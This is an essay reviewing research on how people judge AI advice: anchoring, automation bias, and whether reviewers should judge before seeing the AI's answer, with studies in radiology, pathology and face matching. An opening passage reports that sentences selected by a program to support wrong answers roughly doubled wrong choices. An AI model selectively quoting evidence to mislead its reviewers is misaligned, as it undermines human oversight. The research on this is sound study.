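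When people saw no sentence, they chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. This rose to 31.1% when they read a sentence that the most effective program had picked to support that answer. People chose the right answer 52.5% of the time without a sentence and 74.6% of the time with one picked to support it. The right answer had an advantage, but one genuine quotation could roughly double how often people chose a wrong answer. Sentences that human annotators picked for the same purpose were about equally persuasive.

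Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that quotations were word for word, but Perez and colleagues' results show that this gives little protection against selective quotation. The fact-checking AI looked for evidence on both sides, and its raters could do their own research, whereas Perez and colleagues' readers could not see the rest of the passage. The fact-checking results also count the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good sources and misread them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the quotations did no harm in those cases. Raters might do much worse if the AI's mistake was in selecting the evidence, as Le and colleagues' participants did with the house that looked medium-priced.

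Highlighting part of a case can also sway reviewers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that tutors and lay participants made more wrong decisions when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whether it came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. An AI that marks a region of a scan without giving a verdict still directs the radiologist's attention there and implies that she needn't look elsewhere.

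Miller proposes showing reviewers the evidence for and against each option and letting them choose which options to explore. Perez and colleagues offer some support for the first part. Readers who saw sentences picked to support every answer could answer accurately from about a fifth of the passage. Letting reviewers choose what to explore carries a risk, because people tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people with a view about caffeine searched for its "health risks" or "health benefits" rather than its effects, and did not notice that this slanted the results. A radiologist who suspects a tumour and asks only about tumours could become surer of a wrong finding even if the AI never stated one. Kornowicz's participants mostly avoided this, since those who opened one side of the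 evidence usually opened the other within seconds.

Reviewers can also protect themselves by reading the sources, if the sources are easy to reach. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 online participants decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, where reading a source meant following a link to another site, only 10–28% did so. An explanation from the AI reduced this checking. Of the participants who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who also saw a written explanation.

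The researchers had removed the source names, so participants looked for other signs of reliability. They most often relied on whether a document contained statistics, although they could not know where the numbers came from.

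## Whether seeing advice first distorts judgment or only informs it

Having a reviewer judge first, keeping the judgments apart and hiding the AI's verdict are ways to protect her from the AI's influence. But if the AI is usually right, a reviewer who moves toward its answer will usually become more accurate. She may be making good use of the information, so agreement with the AI is weak evidence of bias.

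If the AI's answer only informs reviewers, its timing should hardly matter. A radiologist who has studied a scan and seen the AI's reading has the same information whichever came first. If her judgment changed with the order, that would suggest something other than the information was affecting it.

### Collins's objection

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that researchers often mistake sensible use of an AI's advice for anchoring. In the classic anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number had no bearing on the answer, so any movement toward it was a mistake. An AI's answer usually does carry information, so moving toward it can be sensible.

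His main example is *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which Rastogi and colleagues had online workers predict whether students would pass a class, with help from a statistical model's predictions. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was that accurate. In the second of two experiments, the model was only about 60% accurate on the main questions. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its prediction did worse than workers who didn't, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring.

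Collins replies that workers could have avoided this only by ignoring the model, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told. Workers who saw the prediction also did much better than the others when it was right. Among the displays the researchers tried, those that made workers less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a right one, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

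*Deciding Fast and Slow* defines anchoring in a way that could settle the matter, as giving the AI's prediction more weight than Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would give it. Suppose a worker's own reading of a student's profile makes failure three times as likely as a pass, and the model predicts a pass. If she believes the model is 85% accurate, and its errors are unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a pass at 65%. If she gave the prediction double weight, she would put it at 91%. She answers "pass" either way, so her answer doesn't show whether she is anchored. If she had known the model was only 60% accurate, the chance would have been 33%, and she should have answered "fail".

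Her mistake in this example comes from a false belief about the model. Guo and colleagues separate such beliefs from poor decisions about when to follow an AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct a false belief, but it would do less for people who know the AI's accuracy and don't make the effort to work out which answer to trust.

Collins thinks the usual problem is instead that people move too far from good advice. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He also reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could choose to use a forecasting model. Those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points did about as well as the model, while those who could change 10 forecasts by any amount made those forecasts worse.

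Even if Collins is right, a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may be a poor check on it. The worker who follows the model at 65% is reasoning correctly, but she still lets its error through when the student fails.

### Movement that accuracy can't justify

One way to detect distortion is to compare how much people change their judgments with how much the advice's accuracy warrants. This requires knowing how accurate they believe the advice is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people don't know how reliable an AI is, there is no single correct amount by which to change their judgments.

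In one study, 377 people in the United States each saw up to 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. About half of the participants had received details of the AI's accuracy and training. On average, participants moved their estimates 7 percentage points toward the AI's answer.

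People moved furthest when the AI's answer contradicted a view they were nearly certain of. Bayes' rule generally implies the reverse. If an AI is right 80% of the time, an answer of "over 21" should move someone who thought that 50% likely to 80%, but someone who thought it 5% likely only to 17%. People who knew the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern, so not knowing it can't be the only explanation. They departed from Bayes' rule, but not simply by giving the AI too much weight. Kovach and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists reading X-rays, in which Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave AI advice too little weight.

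Useless advice provides a cleaner test because it deserves no weight. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told participants in four experiments that the advice was useless. Participants still moved their estimates toward it, and some of this movement remained after the researchers accounted for how much was intentional. The unintended part was about the same whether the advice was good or bad. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (the overuse of invalid advice), had already found that people could not fully discount useless advice.

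Politeness might explain some of this. According to Treffenstädt, Harvey and Fischer suggest that people take a token amount of advice so that advisors will keep offering it, while Soll and Larrick suggest that people follow a social norm. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the anchors less weight, which shows that they could partly tell the difference, but the anchors still affected their judgments. Politeness can't explain that effect, because no one had offered the anchors as advice. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer.

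These experiments are evidence against Collins on one point, because moving toward a worthless number can't be defended as learning. They are also consistent with egocentric discounting. Suppose a reviewer deliberately gives advice a weight of 0.3, and an unintended pull raises it to 0.4. If the advice deserves 0.5, the pull brings her closer to the right weight. If the advice deserves no weight and she means to ignore it, the pull still gives it a weight of 0.1. The same distortion can therefore improve her average accuracy while making her worse at rejecting errors.

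Judging first would not remove this pull. In the usual judge-advisor experiment, people give an estimate before they see the advice, and their final answer can still drift toward it. But the first answer stays on record, so a hospital can see the drift. If a hospital knows that its AI is unreliable on some kind of scan, it would do better to switch the AI off for those scans than to show the AI's reading with a warning.

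### Pushing away from good advice

Rader and colleagues compared the two orders in five studies, and their results don't fit the idea that people simply move their judgments toward advice. In one study, described by the Association for Psychological Science, 605 people guessed the age of someone in a photograph and could earn a bonus for coming within three years. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, and the other half guessed first and could then revise. The researchers told everyone that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was actually the median guess of a separate group, so it was typical of what people would have guessed without it.

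People who received the advice first were less likely to give a final answer close to it than people who had guessed first. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect. People who received the advice first were also less confident in the advice, and in one study this lower confidence statistically accounted for the effect. In another study, they judged the advice less favourably and were more likely to look for further clues.

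Yet in the experiment with deliberately bad advice, people who saw the advice first stayed too close to it. Both results make sense if people who see advice first start from it and then look for reasons to differ. Suppose the man in the photograph is 40. Someone advised "40" may find reasons to think he looks younger and settle on 36, moving away from the correct age. Someone advised "60" may come down to 50, which is better than the advice but still 10 years too high.

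Someone who judges first treats the same advice differently. If she has guessed an age of 38, advice of 40 looks like confirmation and she readily adopts it, while advice of 60 looks wrong and she mostly ignores it. Testing advice against her own guess works when people's unaided guesses are fairly good, as they tend to be for ages, but it would help much less if she had little idea of the answer.

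The results also conflict with those of Koehler and Beauregard, who found that students who saw advice first stayed closer to it and trusted it more. The tasks may explain the difference. Their students knew little about the historical dates, so their own guesses were usually far from the advice, whereas the median guess of a person's age is close to what most people would say. Other work suggests that estimates move away from nearby numbers and toward distant ones. If so, Koehler and Beauregard mostly observed movement toward the advice, while Rader and colleagues observed movement in both directions. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the distance between the advice and people's own guesses within a single comparison of the two designs.

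This is the best evidence that the order itself affects judgment, since both groups had the photograph and the same advice when they gave their final answers. It falls short of proof because people who answer twice may look at the photograph for longer. The advice also informed people, since it improved their guesses in either order.

The push-away effect would have mixed consequences for someone reviewing an AI's work. Reviewers are supposed to look for reasons to disagree, and doing so may help them catch errors. But the bad advice in the experiment was extreme, whereas an AI's mistakes are often close enough to the truth to be plausible. It is hard to predict from these results whether people would push away from plausible errors, as they do from good advice, or accept them.

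### Whether people start from the advice and stop too soon

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number, the anchor, and stop adjusting too early. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants.

| Task | Participants | Effect of the anchor | Stronger with less time? |
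|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the lengths of rivers | 180 | Large pull toward it | No |
| Marking distances between cities on a scale | 290 | Estimates moved away from it | No |
| Choosing between two counts of a letter | 60 | None found | No |
| Typing answers to classic anchoring questions | 368 | Large pull toward it | No |

In the river experiment, estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high anchors than after low ones. The difference was 1,629 km for people with a time limit and 1,507 km for those without one, a gap that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, and a correlation much above 0.09 was inconsistent with the data.

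Some of the tests were weak. In the river experiment, people with a time limit answered much faster but did not report hurrying more. In the distance experiment, everybody had to answer in the last two seconds, whatever the limit. But the limits ranged from one second to two minutes, and it would be odd for all four tests to miss a sizeable effect.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust steadily in one direction until time runs out, and suggest that people may move away from a number and then back toward it. This undermines part of the explanation for Rader and colleagues' results, but the difference they found between the two orders doesn't depend on that part. Anchoring was still strong in Röseler and colleagues' experiments whenever people typed in a number, so the experiments don't show that it is an illusion.

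Even this pull is partly a reasonable response to information. In the river experiment, the anchors were presented as hints that the true length was above or below a given number, and in the experiment with the classic questions they were presented as another participant's answer. Someone who knows little about rivers has good reason to use a hint. Collins's objection therefore applies to some textbook anchoring experiments as well as to studies of AI.

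### A weight of one half in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) reports anchoring among medical experts. In the study, 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

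The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

On average, the pathologists moved 51% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's. In a regression that predicted the final estimate, the pathologist's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues read this as a moderate anchoring effect, and they note that people in advice experiments usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice.

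But a weight of 30% is generally too low. The AI's figure was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so a weight of one half seems reasonable. People give similar weight to human advice. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants' fitted weights were 0.65 for one AI advisor, 0.55 for another and 0.55 for a human expert. The ordinary weight of advice was lower for the second AI advisor (0.41) and the human expert (0.44), so these figures depend heavily on the method.

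It is also unclear how much of the 0.51 reflects the AI's influence, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she then says 30%, she has moved away from the AI, but her reliance score is still 0.25. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5. People rarely give the same estimate again after two weeks, and any random change will raise the score above zero.

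The regression has a similar problem. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI completely, and her errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Her second estimate and the AI's will still both tend to be near the truth, so the AI will appear to have influenced her. If she and the AI are equally accurate and the images vary widely, the regression will give her first estimate and the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.5 each. Real pathologists probably repeat some of their errors, which would lower the AI's apparent weight. The pathologists in the study were more accurate in the second round, so the AI probably had some influence. But the study had no group that estimated the images twice without AI, so the size of that influence is unknown.

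Splitting the cases by accuracy doesn't solve this. The AI's weight was 0.74 where its figure was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 where it was further away. This might mean that pathologists could tell good advice from bad, or only that a fresh look brought them nearer the truth, and so nearer to whichever earlier figure was more accurate. Rosbach and colleagues see the 0.30 as a failure to disregard poor advice, but advice can be less accurate than the reviewer's own estimate and still help. If the truth is 50%, the pathologist says 45% and the AI says 57%, the average is 51%, which is closer to the truth than either estimate.

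The clearest sign of harm is in estimates that crossed a clinical threshold. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold could lead to a misleading result. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), the pathologist moved from the correct side to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct side, again matching the AI. Some of the 38 may again be random changes. Even those caused by the AI don't prove distortion, because a reviewer who sensibly relies on a fallible AI will sometimes adopt its mistakes.

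A better test would add, say, 10 percentage points to the AI's figure on randomly chosen images. Any shift in the final estimates would then have to come from the AI. Researchers could compare that shift with how far the estimates should have moved, given the AI's accuracy.

For half the images in each round, the pathologists had only 10 seconds:

| | No time limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
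| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| AI's weight in the regression | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Moves from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthened the anchoring. But hurried pathologists were also less accurate without the AI, so they had good reason to rely on it more. If the AI was about as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56 under time pressure, close to the increase Rosbach and colleagues observed. Röseler and colleagues did not find stronger anchoring under time pressure, which also favours this explanation, although they studied trivia questions and counting tasks.

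The last row of the table is more worrying because it suggests that hurried pathologists who followed the AI across the threshold ended up further from the correct answer. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

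## What the order does to errors caught and good advice lost

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, all the pathologists saw the AI's estimate together with the image, so the results can't show whether they would have caught more of the AI's errors in another order. Few studies have compared the two orders and reported results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, and their findings conflict.

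### How far a wrong suggestion can pull an expert

A wrong answer shown with the case can badly mislead even specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked, using the standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for all ten training scans and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

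When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating for about 80% of scans. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time and moderately experienced ones 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. At these rates, the very experienced group would have been correct on about 71% of the 40 scans. The inexperienced group would have been correct on about 62%, less than the 70% they would have achieved by copying every suggestion.

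The experiment did not compare orders, because everyone saw the suggestion with the scan. It also had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the 12 scans were harder. But difficulty alone would not explain why inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a scan was.

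In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, this is weak evidence that experience protects people, and experience did not protect Dratsch and colleagues' specialists.

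An AI can also mislead reviewers by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also gave those scans less visual attention. This suggests that judging first might help because radiologists would search each scan before the AI's all-clear could discourage them from searching. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats such evidence as a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from single studies or weaker designs such as simulated reading.

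### What changed when radiologists judged first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders using 19 veterinary radiologists on a task close to their normal work. The radiologists worked at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering both arrangements. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence for every finding, with a red flag if the confidence was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers.

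The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the truth, and favoured X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed. By this standard the AI was right on 94% of the findings, the AI-first radiologists on 91% and the judge-first radiologists on 90%. These percentages are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

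The AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the flagged findings, and the judge-first radiologists reported 65%. The flag itself seems to have influenced them, in addition to the AI's confidence. A finding that the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one it rates at 59%, but only the finding at 61% gets a flag. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that crossing the threshold for a flag raised the chance that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first order and 11 points in the judge-first order.

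The researchers looked at findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the majority view is most reliable. When the AI was right, the AI-first radiologists were right 96% of the time and the judge-first radiologists 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The judge-first group seems to have caught a few more of the AI's errors and rejected slightly more of its good advice. Each of these differences could be due to chance, because the groups had only 11 and 8 people. However, the judge-first group agreed with the AI less often over all findings (89%, compared with 91%), and that difference was statistically significant.

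The order mattered mainly for noncritical findings. The AI-first radiologists reported 76% of the flagged noncritical findings, compared with 65% for the judge-first radiologists. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may put more effort into critical findings, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results.

The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their reluctance may have been reasonable, because only 52% of the AI's flags were right, and the share was probably lower for findings that a radiologist had already looked for and rejected. Revising also meant going back through a list of 33 findings they had just completed.

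The radiologists could also say when they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted one 11% of the time and the judge-first group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the AI had flagged the finding too, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion less often than the judge-first group, 1% of the time compared with 3%. Fogliato and colleagues think the AI-first radiologists took the AI's view more seriously. But agreement with the AI may have reassured these radiologists more than it should have, as in Koehler and Beauregard's illusion of confirmation, because the AI's flag had helped to produce that agreement.

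These figures are uncertain, partly because some radiologists never wanted a second opinion. If the pattern is real, a hospital that relies on its radiologists to refer disagreements might get fewer referrals when they judge before seeing the AI's answer. It could avoid this by having its software refer the disagreements.

The AI-first radiologists also agreed with one another slightly more than the judge-first group did, scoring 0.55 versus 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second radiologist may therefore add a little less as a check if both have seen the same AI output from the start.

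Judging first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the judge-first radiologists felt the AI slowed them down, rating its help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group. They found the AI useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap in usefulness was less than 10 points on the first five X-rays and reached 30 points on the last five, so reviewers who judge first might pay even less attention to the AI after months of use.

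The radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. They also had only one image per patient and no medical history, so they may have behaved differently than they would at work.

### How wrong advice can undo a right first answer

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

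All participants gave their own verdict (high, medium or low) with the AI's rating off the screen, and also confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The only difference was which they did first. In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of those who had not yet seen its rating gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had. But in the two cases the AI got right, 35% of those who had not yet seen its ratings were right on both, compared with 63% of those who had.

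These large effects come from comparing people who had seen the AI's rating with people who had not. They show that the AI influenced people's verdicts, which it could do in either order. A fairer test of the order compares the two groups' decisions when both could see the wrong rating. In that comparison, 43% of the judge-first group and 34% of the AI-first group chose the right verdict, a difference that could be due to chance.

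The judge-first group's accuracy had therefore dropped from 66% to 43% after seeing one wrong rating. Only 10 of the 74 people agreed with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", a rating the AI never gave. Some had probably chosen "medium" from the start, but others seem to have compromised between their own view and the AI's. Counting only the people who accept wrong advice would miss this harm.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants now gave their own verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100. In the cases the AI got wrong where the witnesses pointed to innocence, guilt ratings averaged 18 among people who had not seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. Where the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The AI's mistakes shifted verdicts by about 10 points even though the cases were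 designed to be easy, while its correct ratings made no significant difference.

Judging first again gave little protection. When shown the wrong ratings, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group were right on all three cases. Agudo and colleagues still favour having people judge first, but they warn that the AI's errors are likely to affect the final decision anyway. They suggest having a third party settle any disagreement between the person and the AI, much as the tie-breaker does in the hybrid confirmation tree.

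### When judging first increases agreement with the AI

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found almost the opposite pattern to Fogliato and colleagues. Participants recruited online in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face recognition system was right on 92.5% of the pairs, but the researchers told participants only that it could be wrong.

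In one of their three experiments, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs. For another 40 pairs they judged first, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. People did better with either kind of help than with none. From the researchers' breakdown of errors, it is possible to work out how often people were right:

| | AI-first | Judge-first |
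|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The small difference over all pairs could be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. Judging first led people to agree with the AI more often in the end, whether it was right or wrong.

Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people who judged first were less likely to follow the AI. That is true of the advice they saw, but they saw the AI's answer only when it differed from their own. When the pairs on which they already agreed with the AI are included, the result reverses. The researchers also point out that the judge-first order does better against wrong advice if the pairs where a person's first answer matched the AI's mistake are excluded. That comparison isn't fair either, because it removes the pairs people got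 wrong by themselves from the judge-first results but keeps such pairs in the AI-first results.

The participants were fairly good at deciding when to change their minds. They switched in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people switched in 34% of disagreements where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. It may be easier to recognise a mistake by looking at two faces again than by rereading a hotel review.

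But even a 16% rate of switching lowered accuracy on the pairs the AI got wrong, from 74.4% for first answers to 62.4% after people saw the AI's answer. In the AI-first condition, accuracy on these pairs was 71.7%, which suggests that a wrong label beside the photographs did much less harm. A warning that appears only when the AI disagrees may be harder to ignore than a label on every pair. However, the AI was wrong on only three pairs in each set of 40, so each of these percentages comes from about 260 judgments.

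In another experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so for 27% of the face pairs. They were about as accurate overall as when the answer was always on the screen. They did slightly worse when the AI was right and better when it was wrong, though the improvement could be chance. In the remaining experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask to see how similar it had rated the two faces. They did so for 13% of the pairs, apparently when they doubted the AI, and were then less likely to follow its answer, even when it was right.

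### The studies side by side

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest advantage for judging first. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some received the AI's advice with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Those who judged first were the most accurate, and their confidence best matched their accuracy. Those without advice were the least accurate.

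Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the physicians said while thinking aloud. Those who made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice had studied the clinical information more thoroughly and thought harder about the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Thinking aloud may have made all the physicians more careful, so the benefit of judging first could be smaller when they work silently.

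Several other studies found little or no difference in accuracy. Fogliato and two other colleagues detected no effect of order on anchoring or performance in an earlier experiment with lay participants. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi had people estimate prices with advice from Google's Gemini. The advice improved their estimates by a similar amount in both orders, and they relied on it to a similar degree. Introzzi also had one AI model advise another, and the order again made no difference to performance.

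*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports similar accuracy in the two orders when participants had plenty of time. Those who saw the AI's answer first were faster, with or without time pressure. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide for radiologists, describes several studies of software that marks possible nodules on chest scans. Radiologists worked faster when the marks appeared from the start, and they performed only slightly worse. Fogliato and colleagues' finding that judging first takes no extra time may therefore not hold elsewhere.

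Each pair of percentages in the table gives the share of right answers in the AI-first order, then in the judge-first order. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Participants and task | AI accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs | 94% | 96% / 94% | 62% / 66% | 91% / 90% |
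| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 people judging guilt in 3 cases | 67% | – | 34% / 43% | – |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | 260 people judging guilt in 9 cases | 67% | – | 30% / 31% | – |
| Yin and colleagues | Physicians diagnosing cases aloud | – | – | – | Judge-first better |
| Kokje and colleagues | 86 people matching faces | 92.5% | 94.0% / 95.7% | 71.7% / 62.4% | 92.3% / 93.2% |
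| Introzzi | People estimating prices | – | – | – | Similar |
| *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | People deciding with and without time pressure | – | – | – | Similar without time pressure |

Fogliato and colleagues' figures for right and wrong advice cover only the findings that radiologists seldom dispute. Agudo and colleagues' figures come from the step in which the AI's rating was on the screen. Their second experiment reports the share of people who got all three cases right.

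Except among the physicians in Yin and colleagues' study, the order made little difference to how often people were right overall. Green and Chen found only a small advantage for judging first. The order may matter more for how much people use the AI. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when people saw them before the reviews. Those who read the reviews first often did not revise their opinion after seeing the summary, much like the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study.

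The question is still open. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned experiment, using a forecasting task based on aviation, that will vary both the order of advice and whether people are warned about the AI's accuracy. It has no results yet.

### Whether judging first helps people tell right advice from wrong

A reviewer who catches more of an AI's errors may simply be agreeing with it less often, in which case she also rejects more of its good advice. Or she may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, which psychologists call discrimination. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to discriminate and to act on that judgment.

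Psychologists often separate discrimination from a general readiness to agree with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones has a d′ of 0, however often she agrees with the AI. Applied to the figures in the table, the measure gives:

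| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, AI-first | 96% | 38% | 2.06 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, judge-first | 94% | 34% | 1.97 |
| Kokje and colleagues, AI-first | 94.0% | 28.3% | 2.13 |
| Kokje and colleagues, judge-first | 95.7% | 37.6% | 2.03 |

In both studies, judging before seeing the AI's answer barely changed discrimination (d′). It made the radiologists slightly less inclined to agree with the AI and the face matchers slightly more inclined. "Accepted" includes answers that the reviewer would have given anyway, so a good radiologist who never looked at the AI's output would also have a positive d′.

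Other changes to what people see can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. With a richer display of its advice, people followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). They became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when they should. They still responded appropriately more often overall (about 67% of cases, up from 62%) because most of the advice was right.

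Yin and colleagues' physicians are the exception, since judging first improved their discrimination, perhaps because their AI gave a rationale that they could compare with their own thinking. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag, and Kokje and colleagues' participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", so they had little to examine. But a rationale may not be enough, since Buçinca and colleagues' participants also received explanations, and the designs that made them think harder still made them lose some good advice. Physicians may be better able than lay participants to judge an AI's reasons.

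### How the AI's error rate decides between the orders

If judging first only makes reviewers agree with the AI less, the better order depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose judging first raises accuracy by *g* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is right. It then produces more right answers overall whenever

AI's error rate > *l* / (*l* + *g*)

In Fogliato and colleagues' study, reviewers who judged before seeing the AI's answer did 4 points better when the AI was wrong and 2 points worse when it was right. With those effects, judging first helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than 2 / (2 + 4), or one third, of the time.

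If a hospital had 1,000 findings to check and the AI were wrong on 100, the same rates would mean that AI-first radiologists kept 864 of the AI's 900 right answers and corrected 62 of its errors, for a total of 926 right answers. Judge-first radiologists would keep 846 and correct 66, for a total of 912. Judging first would therefore catch four more errors but lose 18 more good answers. If the AI were wrong on 500 of the findings, judge-first radiologists would get more right, 800 to 790.

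| AI's errors per 1,000 findings | AI alone | AI-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 943 | 926 |
| 100 | 900 | 926 | 912 |
| 333 | 667 | 847 | 847 |
| 500 | 500 | 790 | 800 |

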